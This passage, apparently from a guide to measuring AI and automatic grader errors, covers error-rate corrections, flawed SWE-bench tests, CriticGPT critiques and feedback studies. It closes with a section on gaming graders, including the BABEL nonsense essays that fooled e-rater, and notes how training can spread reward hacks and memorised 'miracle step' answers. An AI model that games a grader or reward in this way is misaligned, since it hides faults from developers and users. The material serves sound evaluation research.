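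*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) took more care. It used an AI grader to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and corrected the results for 65,704 pairs. The grader had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in a trusted sample. The study redrew both the papers and the error rates 10,000 times to get its intervals. It states that it assumes constant error rates across all pairs.

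Even so, such a sample gives little information about rare events. The grader wrongly called three of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, an error rate of 3.2%. If it called 5% of some group of pairs similar, correcting for that error rate would lower the share to about 2%. With two more errors in the trusted sample, the corrected share would be zero.

### Comparing two systems

The most misleading results come from comparing AI systems on which the grader has different error rates. Suppose 60% of the answers from each of two systems meet the criterion. The lenient grader fails 5% of those answers for both systems, but it passes 20% of the first system's faulty answers and 30% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more confidently. The grader then reports pass rates of 65% and 69%. Correcting both with the first system's error rates gives 60% and 65.3%, which widens the second system's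 false lead from 4 points to 5.3.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe real case. Two AI graders marked answers by the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma's true score in biology was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
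|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Human marks adjusted by the grader | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put the better model 22 to 33 points behind, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the grader, the false-pass and false-fail rates added up to 91% on Gemma's answers and 62% on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval with Mistral Large then ran from −64 to +53 points.

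The last row uses a method called PPI++. It starts from human marks on a sample of each system's own answers and uses the grader only to adjust them:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + *λ* × (grader's pass rate on all answers − grader's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose that people pass 58% of a sample, and the grader passes 62% of the same sample and 65% of all the answers. The full set seems slightly better than the sample, so with *λ* at 0.8 the estimate rises by 80% of the 3-point difference, to 60.4%. PPI++ sets *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader is useless, *λ* is near zero and the estimate stays close to the human pass rate. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ estimates more precise than those from the Rogan-Gladen correction. But PPI++ needs new human marks for every system, and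 in biology it made Gemma's lead about three times too large.

In mathematics, the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points. The graders seemed equally accurate on both, within the margin of error, but the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. PPI++ estimated the difference to within about a point. Fiedler therefore treats a comparison of error rates only as a way to spot problems, because a grader can have similar rates on both models and still give misleading results. Developers comparing systems should publish the error rates for each one, with intervals, and make a weaker claim when the rates differ or are high.

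### Running known solutions through the grader

A developer can look for both errors by giving the grader solutions whose correct verdicts are already known, which avoids waiting for people to mark new work. For the programming exercise, the correct solutions would include the model solution and the function that tracks the two largest numbers. If the grader fails that function because it never sorts the list, that is a false fail.

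Faulty solutions are easy to make from correct ones. Deleting `set` from the model solution produces a function that returns 5 for 5, 5, 3, and deleting the check for short lists produces one that crashes on 4, 4. Crediting either function with the behaviour it has lost is a false pass. Students make other mistakes too, so the list should also include faulty work they have submitted.

The correct solutions need to differ from one another. Wrenn, Krishnamurthi and Fisler (*Who Tests the Testers?*, 2018) discovered this while checking tests they had refined over several years for their programming course at Brown University. They used tests submitted by students on the course to look for faults that their own tests had missed. At first they kept every student's set of tests that accepted the instructors' solution, but later they kept only the sets that accepted several different correct solutions.

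| Share of programs rejected by | DocDiff | Nile | Filesystem | MapReduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructors' tests alone | 34% | 35% | 22% | 28% |
| Those plus student tests that accept one correct solution | 98% | 97% | 52% | 89% |
| Those plus student tests that accept several | 46% | 35% | 26% | 57% |

Many of the students' tests required behaviour that the assignment left open. In one of the paper's simplified examples, students build a search tree, and the assignment does not specify whether repeated values go on the left or the right. A student who puts them on the left may write a test that requires this. If the instructors' solution does the same, the test looks sound, but it fails every correct program that puts repeated values on the right.

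The remedy was to write between two and seven more correct solutions for each assignment, which differed wherever the assignment allowed a choice. A set of tests had to accept all of them. If the last row is right, tests screened with only one solution had failed nearly all the correct DocDiff programs. The instructors' own tests were too lenient on MapReduce, where they passed about half of the faulty programs, and 40% of the programs they passed were faulty.

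On Nile, the first and last rows match because none of the students' sets of tests accepted all the correct solutions, so the last figure comes from the instructors' tests alone. The match therefore doesn't show that the instructors' tests were thorough. Wrenn and colleagues discarded a student's whole set if one test in it was bad, and keeping the good tests might have uncovered more faults.

They recommend looking at each program that the instructors' tests accept but a student's test rejects. If the student's test is fair, the instructor adds it to the instructors' tests. Otherwise, the instructor writes a correct solution that the student's test wrongly rejects. The same procedure would work for an AI grader, with a clearer criterion in place of a new test.

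### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, has the same problem on a larger scale. It gives an AI system a reported issue from a real software project and tests the system's fix. The tests come from the project's own fix, so they sometimes require details that only the author of that fix knew. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) cites a 2024 review in which engineers flagged 61.1% of sampled tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI used that review to choose 500 better tasks, called SWE-bench Verified.

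Bad tests remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

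The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them. That share is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably, where false passes would be more likely.

These false fails did not affect all systems equally. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. A system that has seen the original repair in training can pass an unfair test that an equally capable system will fail if it hasn't seen the repair.

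OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The audit also checked for tests that were too easy to pass, which engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task whose tests require a wrong answer. The value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the "is not one of" check should return true, but the test requires it to return false.

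The company Datacurve estimated both error rates for SWE-Bench Pro, as VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in May 2026. It had ten configurations of leading models attempt 30 of the tasks three times each. The tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. These figures warrant some caution because Datacurve promotes its own benchmark, DeepSWE, as the better alternative, and because an AI grader decided which solutions were correct.

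These error rates also show that the Rogan-Gladen correction can give badly wrong results when applied to other tasks and models. With them, a perfect system would score 76%. According to OpenAI, the best models had reached 80.3% on the 731 public tasks, which the formula would correct to 106%. The 30 tasks may have been unusually bad, Datacurve's grader may have accepted wrong solutions, or the later models may have known more about what the tests required.

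Datacurve reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's own tests. *Veritas* (2026) found that in 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the tests gave full marks to the official repair with one piece removed, though some of the removed pieces may have been inessential. Both results can be right, because Datacurve counted errors on ordinary attempts, while *Veritas* searched for faulty solutions that would pass. A grader can have a very low false pass rate on ordinary work and still have many gaps that a system could find.

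Developers tend to notice false fails more than false passes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 defects in the checking programs for a set of software tasks, of which 24 caused false fails and only 2 caused false passes. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the AI model. They now investigate the checking program whenever several independently written solutions agree with each other but not with it. A false pass doesn't produce this kind of disagreement, so the 24 to 2 ratio is weak evidence of how common each error is.

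### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Whether a pass is false also depends on what the mark is meant to measure. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. A pass is right if the criterion is "gives the right answer" but false if it is "simplifies the fraction correctly".

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined such cases in a small Qwen model that they had trained with a reward for the right final answer. Four people read its solutions to competition problems and sorted the flaws they found into six types:

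| Flaw in a solution with the right answer | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a condition | Dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing 1, 2 and 3, then asserting a rule for all numbers | 21 |
| Miracle step | Confused working, then the right answer from nowhere | 21 |
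| Unproved assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be right | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The miracle steps probably come partly from memory. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws.

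Checking only final answers overstated what the model could do. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it reached the right answer to about 58% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. When only solutions with valid reasoning counted, the figure was 26.7%. The gap would be smaller for a single attempt, because 1,024 attempts give the model many chances to guess or recall the answer.

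Stronger models also reached right answers through invalid reasoning. Mang and colleagues gave them 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through invalid reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with invalid reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with invalid reasoning. The researchers chose these questions to provoke the problem, and newer models may do better.

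The researchers then trained the same base model with a reward from a grader that scored the whole solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric for each problem. The share of AIME problems with a valid solution rose to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell by 71%. Harmless errors became more common, perhaps because the solutions were longer. The rubric grader also made false passes. Of the solutions it gave full marks, 17.6% had invalid reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the grader and judged the final results, but human checks found no sign that it favoured the new model.

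### Which error costs more

If 60 of 100 answers are good, replacing the lenient grader with the strict one removes 6 false passes and adds 6 false fails, so the strict grader is better only if a false pass does more harm than a false fail. If 30 are good, the change on average removes 10.5 false passes and adds 3 false fails, so the strict grader is better unless a false fail does at least 3.5 times as much harm as a false pass.

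In an exam, a false fail can deprive a student of a qualification, but the student has a reason to appeal, while nobody appeals a false pass. A false pass in a medical exam may harm patients, which can justify a strict grader with a quick human review of failed answers. In a weekly exercise, the main harm of a false pass is that the student never learns about the mistake. A false fail can be worse there if it convinces the student that a sound method is wrong.

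In a benchmark, grading errors that affect all systems equally mostly shrink the gaps between their scores, while unequal errors can put the wrong system first. The relative importance of the two errors also changes as systems improve. False passes inflate the scores of weak systems because they produce a lot of faulty work. Strong systems produce mostly correct work, so false fails cap their scores and make progress look as if it has stopped.

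False passes are usually more dangerous than false fails in a training reward, because training makes whatever earns the reward more common, including faults the grader misses. The danger is greatest on hard problems. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, wrong solutions receive four-fifths of the lenient grader's rewards and more than half of the strict grader's. False fails mostly waste good attempts, but a grader that always rejects an unusual correct method will train the model to stop using it.

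The same arithmetic applies when a developer has a model retry until the grader accepts a solution. If 5% of the model's attempts are correct, the solution the lenient grader accepts is wrong 80% of the time, however many attempts the developer allows.

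## Checking the written feedback

A correct mark can come with wrong reasons, and the methods for measuring agreement and error would not detect this, because they compare only marks. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, looked for such cases in CriticBench, a benchmark that treats an AI critique as good if it reaches the right verdict on a solution. Human reviewers judged the critiques themselves:

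| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Poor critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

The reviewers rated 68% of the critiques with the right verdict as good, compared with 78% of those with the wrong verdict. A right verdict didn't indicate a good critique, so the written feedback needs to be checked separately.

### What makes feedback good

In an influential 2007 review, John Hattie and Helen Timperley argued that feedback should show learners what the goal is, how they are doing and what to do next. A year later, Valerie Shute reviewed research on feedback during learning and concluded that feedback should be specific, explain why an answer is wrong, and guide another attempt without overwhelming the student or giving away the answer.

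A check on feedback usually covers four qualities drawn from this work. The comments below are about the second-last-item function.

| Quality | A comment that has it | A comment that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "For 5, 5, 3 your function returns 5 instead of 3." | "Your function fails on negative numbers." |
| Complete | Covers repeated values and short lists | Covers repeated values only |
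| Specific | Names an input and the wrong result | "Check your edge cases." |
| Usable | "What should the list contain before you take the second-last item?" | Pastes in the model solution |

What makes a comment usable depends on who receives it. A student who gets the model solution on the first attempt loses the practice of working it out, but an AI system revising its own code doesn't need that practice, and the exact fix may be the most useful comment it could get.

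The simplest ratings are yes or no. *Generative AI for Programming Education* (2023) uses them for one-sentence programming hints. Experts decide whether each hint is correct, whether it is informative, and whether it leaves the student something to do. An incorrect hint automatically fails the other two criteria. The experts judge the longer explanation behind the hint separately, since a good hint can rest on bad reasoning.

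### A rubric for human and machine feedback

In August 2026 researchers at the University of Illinois published a more detailed rubric. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, score a comment from 0 to 2 on each of five criteria:

| Criterion | Earns 2 points | Earns 0 points |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Names something important that the student got right | Ignores what is right or praises what is wrong |
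| Identification | Clearly states at least one critical error | Misses the main problem or calls something correct wrong |
| Guidance | Gives clear advice that is likely to help | Gives no advice or misleading advice |
| Concealment | Reveals nothing the student did not already understand | Gives the full answer or the missing piece |
| Conversational tone | Speaks to the student clearly and briefly | Is confusing, too long or not addressed to the student |

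They tested it on 90 student answers to 15 questions from an introductory Python course. For each question, students had to explain in plain English what a short piece of code does. One function prints two numbers, smaller first, and a student described it line by line instead of stating its purpose. A comment that suggested summarising the overall effect got full marks. Another comment revealed that the function always prints the smaller number first, and it scored zero for concealment.

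Nine teaching assistants each commented on 30 answers, giving 270 comments, three per answer. OpenAI's o1 model wrote another 90. The assistants and the model received nearly the same instructions, covering all five criteria. Three of the researchers then scored the comments without knowing who had written them. They practised on three batches of 20, settled their differences after each batch, and scored the rest independently. The final score on each criterion was the median of their three scores.

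o1's comments averaged 8.50 out of 10, and the assistants' averaged 7.91. Individual assistants ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, and two of them scored higher than o1. The main difference was consistency, as 79% of o1's comments scored 8 or more, compared with 62% of the assistants'. The best assistant was a co-instructor with an interest in teaching methods. The weakest assistant typically wrote "Incorrect answer" and then gave the solution. Longer comments tended to score higher, but the assistant who wrote the most scored below average.

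The raters agreed only moderately. Quadratic weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.55 to 0.58 for the total score and 0.44 to 0.46 for identification, where they gave identical scores on about 70% of comments. Nearly every comment earned 2 points for tone, so kappa for tone fell as low as 0.24 even though the raters gave identical scores over 90% of the time.

The researchers also had o1 score all 360 comments. Its kappa with the human raters was 0.31 to 0.41 for the total and only 0.14 to 0.28 for identification. It scored its own comments higher than the human raters did, and the assistants' comments lower. Using a different model as the rater may not solve this. Chen, Haldar and colleagues cite research finding that models favour text that is predictable to them, and similar text is predictable to models trained on similar data.

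The average of 8.50 does not show how often o1's comments were wrong. A comment can earn full marks for identification by stating one real error, even if it leaves out two others. The researchers found that a zero on any criterion made a comment unacceptable in practice. Yet a comment that misses the main problem can still total 8, which they describe as generally acceptable. An instructor who uses this rubric should set a minimum for each criterion as well as for the total, and count false alarms and missed errors separately.

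### Counting false alarms and missed faults

Two figures are standard for this:

precision = real faults reported ÷ all faults reported

recall = real faults reported ÷ all real faults

Suppose feedback on the second-last-item function reports three faults: it mishandles 5, 5, 3, it crashes on a one-number list, and it fails on negative numbers. Only the first two are real, so precision is 2/3. If the function also gives a wrong result for 4, 4, which the feedback missed, recall is 2/3 as well. But someone could reasonably treat 4, 4 as part of the fault with repeated values, which would raise recall to 100%. Two studies can report different recall for the same feedback because they count faults differently.

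Raising precision usually lowers recall, and developers of writing tools long ago chose precision. Criterion, an online service from ETS, scores essays and points out errors in grammar and usage. Its developers preferred to flag fewer errors so that a larger share of its flags would be correct. Many users are still learning English and cannot tell when a flag is wrong, so a false alarm may lead them to change a correct sentence.

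In 2008 Joel Tetreault of ETS and Martin Chodorow of Hunter College described a detector for wrong prepositions with a precision of 84% and a recall of about 19%. In essays with 100 wrong prepositions, it would flag about 23 prepositions, of which 19 would be real errors. It would miss the other 81 errors, which is acceptable if a teacher also reads the essays, but not if the student assumes that every unflagged preposition is correct.

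Early language models had the opposite trade-off, though nobody intended it. In a 2025 study by Iria Estévez-Ayres and colleagues, summarised by Chen, Haldar and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 checked 52 student programs for three typical errors. The programs came from a course on concurrent programming, where several parts of a program run at once. The models found nearly all the real errors, but their precision never exceeded 44%, so most of their reports were false alarms. Their average accuracy was about 50%. A tool that never reported anything would have been right 85% of the time, because most of the programs didn't contain these errors.

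The same review covers three earlier studies, which show how error rates depend on the task and on who does the checking:

- In 2023 Rishabh Balse and colleagues had two instructors check GPT-3.5's explanations of 30 faulty Python programs. It found at least one real error in 28 of the programs. But 15 explanations contained a false statement, 10 left out an error, and only 10 were entirely right.
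- In 2024 Qinjin Jia and colleagues checked feedback on students' project reports sentence by sentence. They found invented content in 23.5% of GPT-4's feedback. The best automatic detector they tried was poor at finding it.
- Also in 2024, Charles Koutcheme and colleagues had GPT-4 judge programming feedback. It decided that GPT-3.5's feedback found every issue and invented none about 70% of the time, and that its own did so 99% of the time. GPT-4 had also been more generous than human experts when judging the same feedback, so the 99% is probably too high.

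All of these models are now old, even those in the 2025 study. Newer ones very likely make fewer mistakes, but GPT-4's verdicts showed a bias and so did o1's two years later, which is a reason to measure the improvement with human checks.

Those checks have a weakness too, because people miss faults. If researchers count every AI comment the instructor did not make as a false alarm, they penalise the AI for finding faults the instructor missed. Wei Dai and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GPT-4's feedback on student project proposals. When GPT-4 commented on an aspect of a proposal that the instructor had not mentioned, a human assessor approved the comment 90% of the time. Researchers should therefore have someone judge each unmatched comment on its merits.

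A specific comment about a program is often easy to check. If a grader writes that the second-last-item function "fails on negative numbers" and gives the input −2, −5, −7, we can run the function on it. The function returns −5, which is right, so the comment is a false alarm. Developers could require an AI grader to give an input for every fault it reports, then run the program on those inputs and discard comments that turn out to be wrong. This would not find faults the grader missed, and it cannot test comments about style or clarity.

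### What students do with wrong feedback

Laboratory studies have found that people who get deliberately inaccurate feedback are less likely to master simple tasks. In one study, participants did not start learning immediately when the feedback became accurate. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) examined whether a real AI grader's mistakes did similar harm. Students in a programming course described short pieces of code in plain English, saw the grader's mark and feedback, and then answered slightly modified versions of the same questions.

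The feedback included example answers and a labelled diagram whatever the mark, so a student with a false pass could have found the mistake by reading it. Many skimmed or skipped the feedback once they saw they had passed, and being marked right seemed to make students reluctant to admit they were wrong. They did worse on the later questions as a result. Stronger students noticed false passes less often than weaker ones and lost more from them, perhaps because they were more confident in their answers.

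False fails did less consistent harm. They lowered later performance among students who were surveyed, but not among those who were interviewed. The harm often came from a student rewording a correct answer until it was too vague. Li and colleagues suggest that the interviewed students avoided this harm because they explained their thinking to an interviewer. A course could encourage something similar by showing students the example answer and asking them to compare it with their own before revealing the mark.

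Students are more likely to suspect a grader of being too harsh than too lenient. *Attitudes surrounding an imperfect AI autograder* (2021) studied a grader that was about 90% accurate and found that students overestimated how often it marked correct answers wrong. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher recalls that students challenge the tool's deductions much sooner than they would the teacher's own. Complaints can therefore help a school find correct work that was marked wrong, but they will reveal few of the faults the grader missed.

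### Why preference does not show correctness

Many studies ask students whether they liked the feedback, and AI feedback often does well. The best designs hide the source from students. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025) reports one such study from a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana. The researchers randomly assigned answers to six language models or to human teaching assistants, and students rated the comments without knowing who had written them. For some answers, another model rewrote the assistants' comments in ChatGPT's style, instructed to keep the content the same. If students preferred the rewritten comments to the originals, tone would be the likely reason.

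Poličar and colleagues conclude that the models' feedback was about as good as the assistants'. But five of the six models disagreed with the assistants on 10% to 15% of the grading criteria, and the smallest model disagreed on about a quarter. Students' ratings of the feedback do not show which comments were based on verdicts that differed from the assistants'.

Students may not recognise machine feedback. In a 2025 study by Sylvio Rüdian and colleagues, 32 trainee teachers received comments from either a teacher or a Llama model. The trainees found the two about equally helpful. Of the 22 who guessed the source, 13 were right, compared with the 11 expected by chance. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

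Balse and colleagues' study shows most clearly that readers can value feedback with mistakes in it. Teaching assistants ranked explanations written by GPT-3.5 and by their peers without knowing the source. GPT-3.5's average rank was 2.48, almost the same as the best human's 2.45, even though half of its explanations contained a false statement. These readers knew the subject better than most students do, and a student who could reliably spot a false comment would need feedback less.

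*Scaling Formative Feedback in Programming Education through Mastery Learning and AI* (Zhang and Pastorino, 2026) found that students at Duke University preferred AI feedback to a grade with no comments. Only nine students took part, and they might have preferred almost any readable comment to a bare grade. In the system they used, one request to GPT-4.1 checks the program against each rubric item and records evidence, and a later request turns this diagnosis into friendly comments. An instructor can therefore check the diagnosis without being swayed by the tone. This separation should make invented faults less likely, but the survey cannot confirm that because it measured students' opinions.

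Low satisfaction is equally weak evidence that feedback is bad. Orgill (2026) describes a study in which students with access to an AI grader wrote proofs that scored 11% better than other students' proofs. Only about half said they were satisfied with the grader and that it had helped. Copeland (2026) points out in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* that many students distrust grading they know or suspect to be AI-made. This distrust can also lower their opinion of the feedback.

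### Testing feedback by its effect

A more direct test is to see whether the work improves. Some learners get the feedback, others don't, and someone who doesn't know which is which marks the revised work. In 2024 Jennifer Meyer and colleagues did a version of this with 459 secondary school students learning English, using a scoring program to mark the essays. Students who received GPT-3.5's feedback revised their essays slightly better (by 0.19 standard deviations) than students who were only told to revise. They also rated the feedback as much more useful (by 1.19 standard deviations) than the other group rated the instruction to revise. The two groups did not differ significantly on a new essay.

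Programming studies found a similar gap between better work and lasting learning. Yiqiu Zhou and colleagues gave one group of students GPT-4's explanations of error messages for half the tasks in each course module, then withdrew them. With the explanations, students submitted slightly better work and got stuck less often. Nearly all of these benefits disappeared once students lost the explanations. Anyone checking feedback should therefore specify whether they are testing the revised work or what the student can do later without help.

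The test also needs a comparison group and an independent marker. *The Effectiveness of Rubric-Based LLM Feedback for Programming Assessments* (Raj, Muppa and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which four student researchers solved programming problems, received feedback from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and spent up to another 40 minutes revising. Their scores rose by an average of 17.5 points out of 100. But nobody revised without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. Claude also marked both versions, and a programmer who follows a marker's advice will probably get a higher score from that marker whether or not the advice is good.

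### A weaker model in place of the student

Testing feedback on students is slow, and a bad comment can harm them before anyone measures its effect. *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023) used a weaker model in place of students. GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence hint and an explanation of the faults in a student's program. GPT-3.5 then tried to repair the program ten times with the explanation and ten times without it. A repair counted as successful if it passed all the exercise's tests.

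The student received the hint only if two conditions held:

- At least as many repairs succeeded with the explanation as without it.
- At least five repairs succeeded with the explanation, or at least three more than without it.

If a hint failed, GPT-4 tried again, up to three attempts in all. For a program that checks whether a word reads the same backwards, successful repairs rose from two without the explanation to six with it, so the hint passed. For a program that merges two words letter by letter, GPT-4 misidentified the bug in all three attempts. GPT-3.5 made eight, six and five successful repairs without the explanations and none with them. The prompt allowed GPT-3.5 to reject an explanation instead of attempting a repair, so some of those zeros may reflect rejected explanations rather than failed repairs.

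Two human tutors judged the hints for 79 faulty programs from three sets of exercises. The table shows the share of hints that they considered good:

| | Basic algorithms | Text patterns | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 66.0% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| Human tutors | 92.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4 with all checks | 94.7% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| Programs that got a hint after the checks | 76.0% | 87.5% | 73.3% |

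Only part of the improvement came from the stand-in student. GPT-4 also received a failing test and, where possible, a repaired program, and these additions alone raised the share of good hints to 82.0%, 91.7% and 93.3%. The final check withheld hints for between an eighth and just over a quarter of the programs, much as Criterion gives no feedback when its confidence is low, so a human tutor would have to help those students.

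A stronger stand-in made the check worse. With GPT-4 playing the student, the share of good hints fell to 84.8% on basic algorithms, because GPT-4 often repaired the program even when the explanation was wrong. The running example shows why. Suppose that a weak and a strong model each try ten times to repair the second-last-item function, with these results:

| Comment | Successful repairs by the weak model | Successful repairs by the strong model |
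|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 |
| "For 5, 5, 3 your function returns 5. Repeated values should count once." | 8 | 10 |
| "Your function fails on negative numbers." | 1 | 10 |

The weak model follows the false alarm and perhaps sorts the numbers by absolute value. The function would then return 7 for the list 7, −9, 2, when the correct result is 2. Under Phung and colleagues' rule, the correct comment passes and the false alarm fails when the weak model is used. Both comments pass with the strong model, because it ignores the false alarm and finds the real faults by itself.

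A weak model can also succeed when the feedback's explanation is wrong. A comment on the same function might read, "Sorting puts equal numbers in a random order, so remove repeats first, and return None if fewer than two values are left." The advice is sound, and a program that follows it passes every test, but the reason it gives is false because the order of equal numbers makes no difference here. A student who read the comment would repair the function and learn something untrue about sorting.

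Such cases got through in practice. Of the 19 explanations for basic algorithms that passed the check, the tutors judged one or two, about 9%, to be wrong. The check also depends on the tests, and the text-pattern exercise had only one test. Phung and colleagues did not give the hints to students, so their results show that tutors approved of the hints, not that students learned from them.

### AI critiques of AI work

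AI developers, by contrast, need critiques because people who rate AI output for training often miss its faults. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended this to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques.

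Missed faults are hard to count when nobody knows all the faults in a program, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. Raters could then check other critiques of that code against a known bug. They also agreed with each other more when they had the bug's description.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But its critiques also included invented bugs and trivial complaints much more often than human ones did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the real bug, but also to include an invented one.

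The researchers made this balance adjustable. Their system generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of:

quality score predicted by a model + length weight × number of passages criticised

With a higher length weight, CriticGPT finds more bugs but raises more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

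Later work has tried to score critiques without human raters. *SQLCritic* (2025) scores critiques of database queries in two ways. It checks whether the critique is right about the query having an error, and it uses a GPT model to compare the critique with a human-written one. The comparison goes through the query clause by clause and marks criticism of a sound clause as redundant, which catches false alarms. However, the method needs a human critique for every query, and it may penalise a critique for pointing out a real fault that the human missed.

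Tang and colleagues score a critique by the correction it produces. A model reads a solution to a mathematics or multiple-choice question, criticises it and writes a corrected version. The score is the share of corrected answers that are right. When models criticised their own answers, only OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, improved. Some of the others ended up with fewer right answers than before, which can happen when a model mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one and changes it.

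This score can give credit for a critique that contributed nothing, because the model that writes the critique also writes the correction and can ignore the solution and solve the problem afresh. Phung and colleagues designed their test to reduce this weakness. Tang and colleagues adjusted their instructions and added a check to discourage models from starting afresh, but a strong model may still score well mainly because it can solve the problem.

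Keeping the correcting model fixed helps separate the ability to critique from the ability to correct. *ToolRM* (2025) has one small model write requests to software tools and revise them after reading a critique, and changes only the critic. The small model's accuracy was 11.4 points higher with a specially trained critic than with no critic, but only 2.0 points higher than with the same critic before training, so most of the gain came from having a critic at all. The trained critic's output was also about a third as long as before training, so it takes less compute to use.

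An improved answer does not show that every statement in the critique was true. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a way to investigate this with critiques of video captions. The researchers start with human critiques that are accurate, complete and constructive, and have language models spoil one of these qualities at a time. They can then compare the captions produced from the original and spoiled critiques. A developer could use the same method to check a test that judges critiques by their effect before relying on it. If replacing "fails on 5, 5, 3" with the false claim "fails on negative numbers" does not reduce the number of successful repairs, the test cannot detect that kind of false alarm.

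## Testing the grader on work written to please it

A grader can agree closely with trusted marks on ordinary work and still be open to gaming, which means giving it work that earns high marks without the quality they are meant to measure. Developers have to test for gaming deliberately, because a sample of honest answers may contain no examples of it. Gaming matters more when the answers come from an AI model in training, because if a rare trick happens to earn high marks, training can make the model use it regularly.

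### Nonsense essays and the ETS detector

In about 2001, ETS invited 27 people to write essays that would mislead e-rater, its essay-scoring engine. Getting a score that was too high was easier than getting one that was too low. The most misleading entry repeated one paragraph 37 times, according to *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020).

*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a more systematic attack. In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of fluent nonsense, in four weeks of weekly meetings. They worked from ETS's published account of what e-rater measures, including the length and rarity of words. Such features are proxes in Ellis Page's sense, and BABEL produces them in essays that have no meaning.

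The essays scored highly on all four engines the team could access. Perelman paid for e-rater's marks on a practice site for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. Of 38 essays, 16 got the top mark of 6 and none got less than 4. One of the top essays contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Length helped too, as 14 of the 16 top essays had between 950 and 999 words.

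In the real exam, a person also marks each essay. If that mark differs too much from e-rater's, a second person's mark replaces e-rater's. A BABEL essay would therefore almost certainly fail, so the experiment exposed a weakness in e-rater rather than in the exam as a whole.

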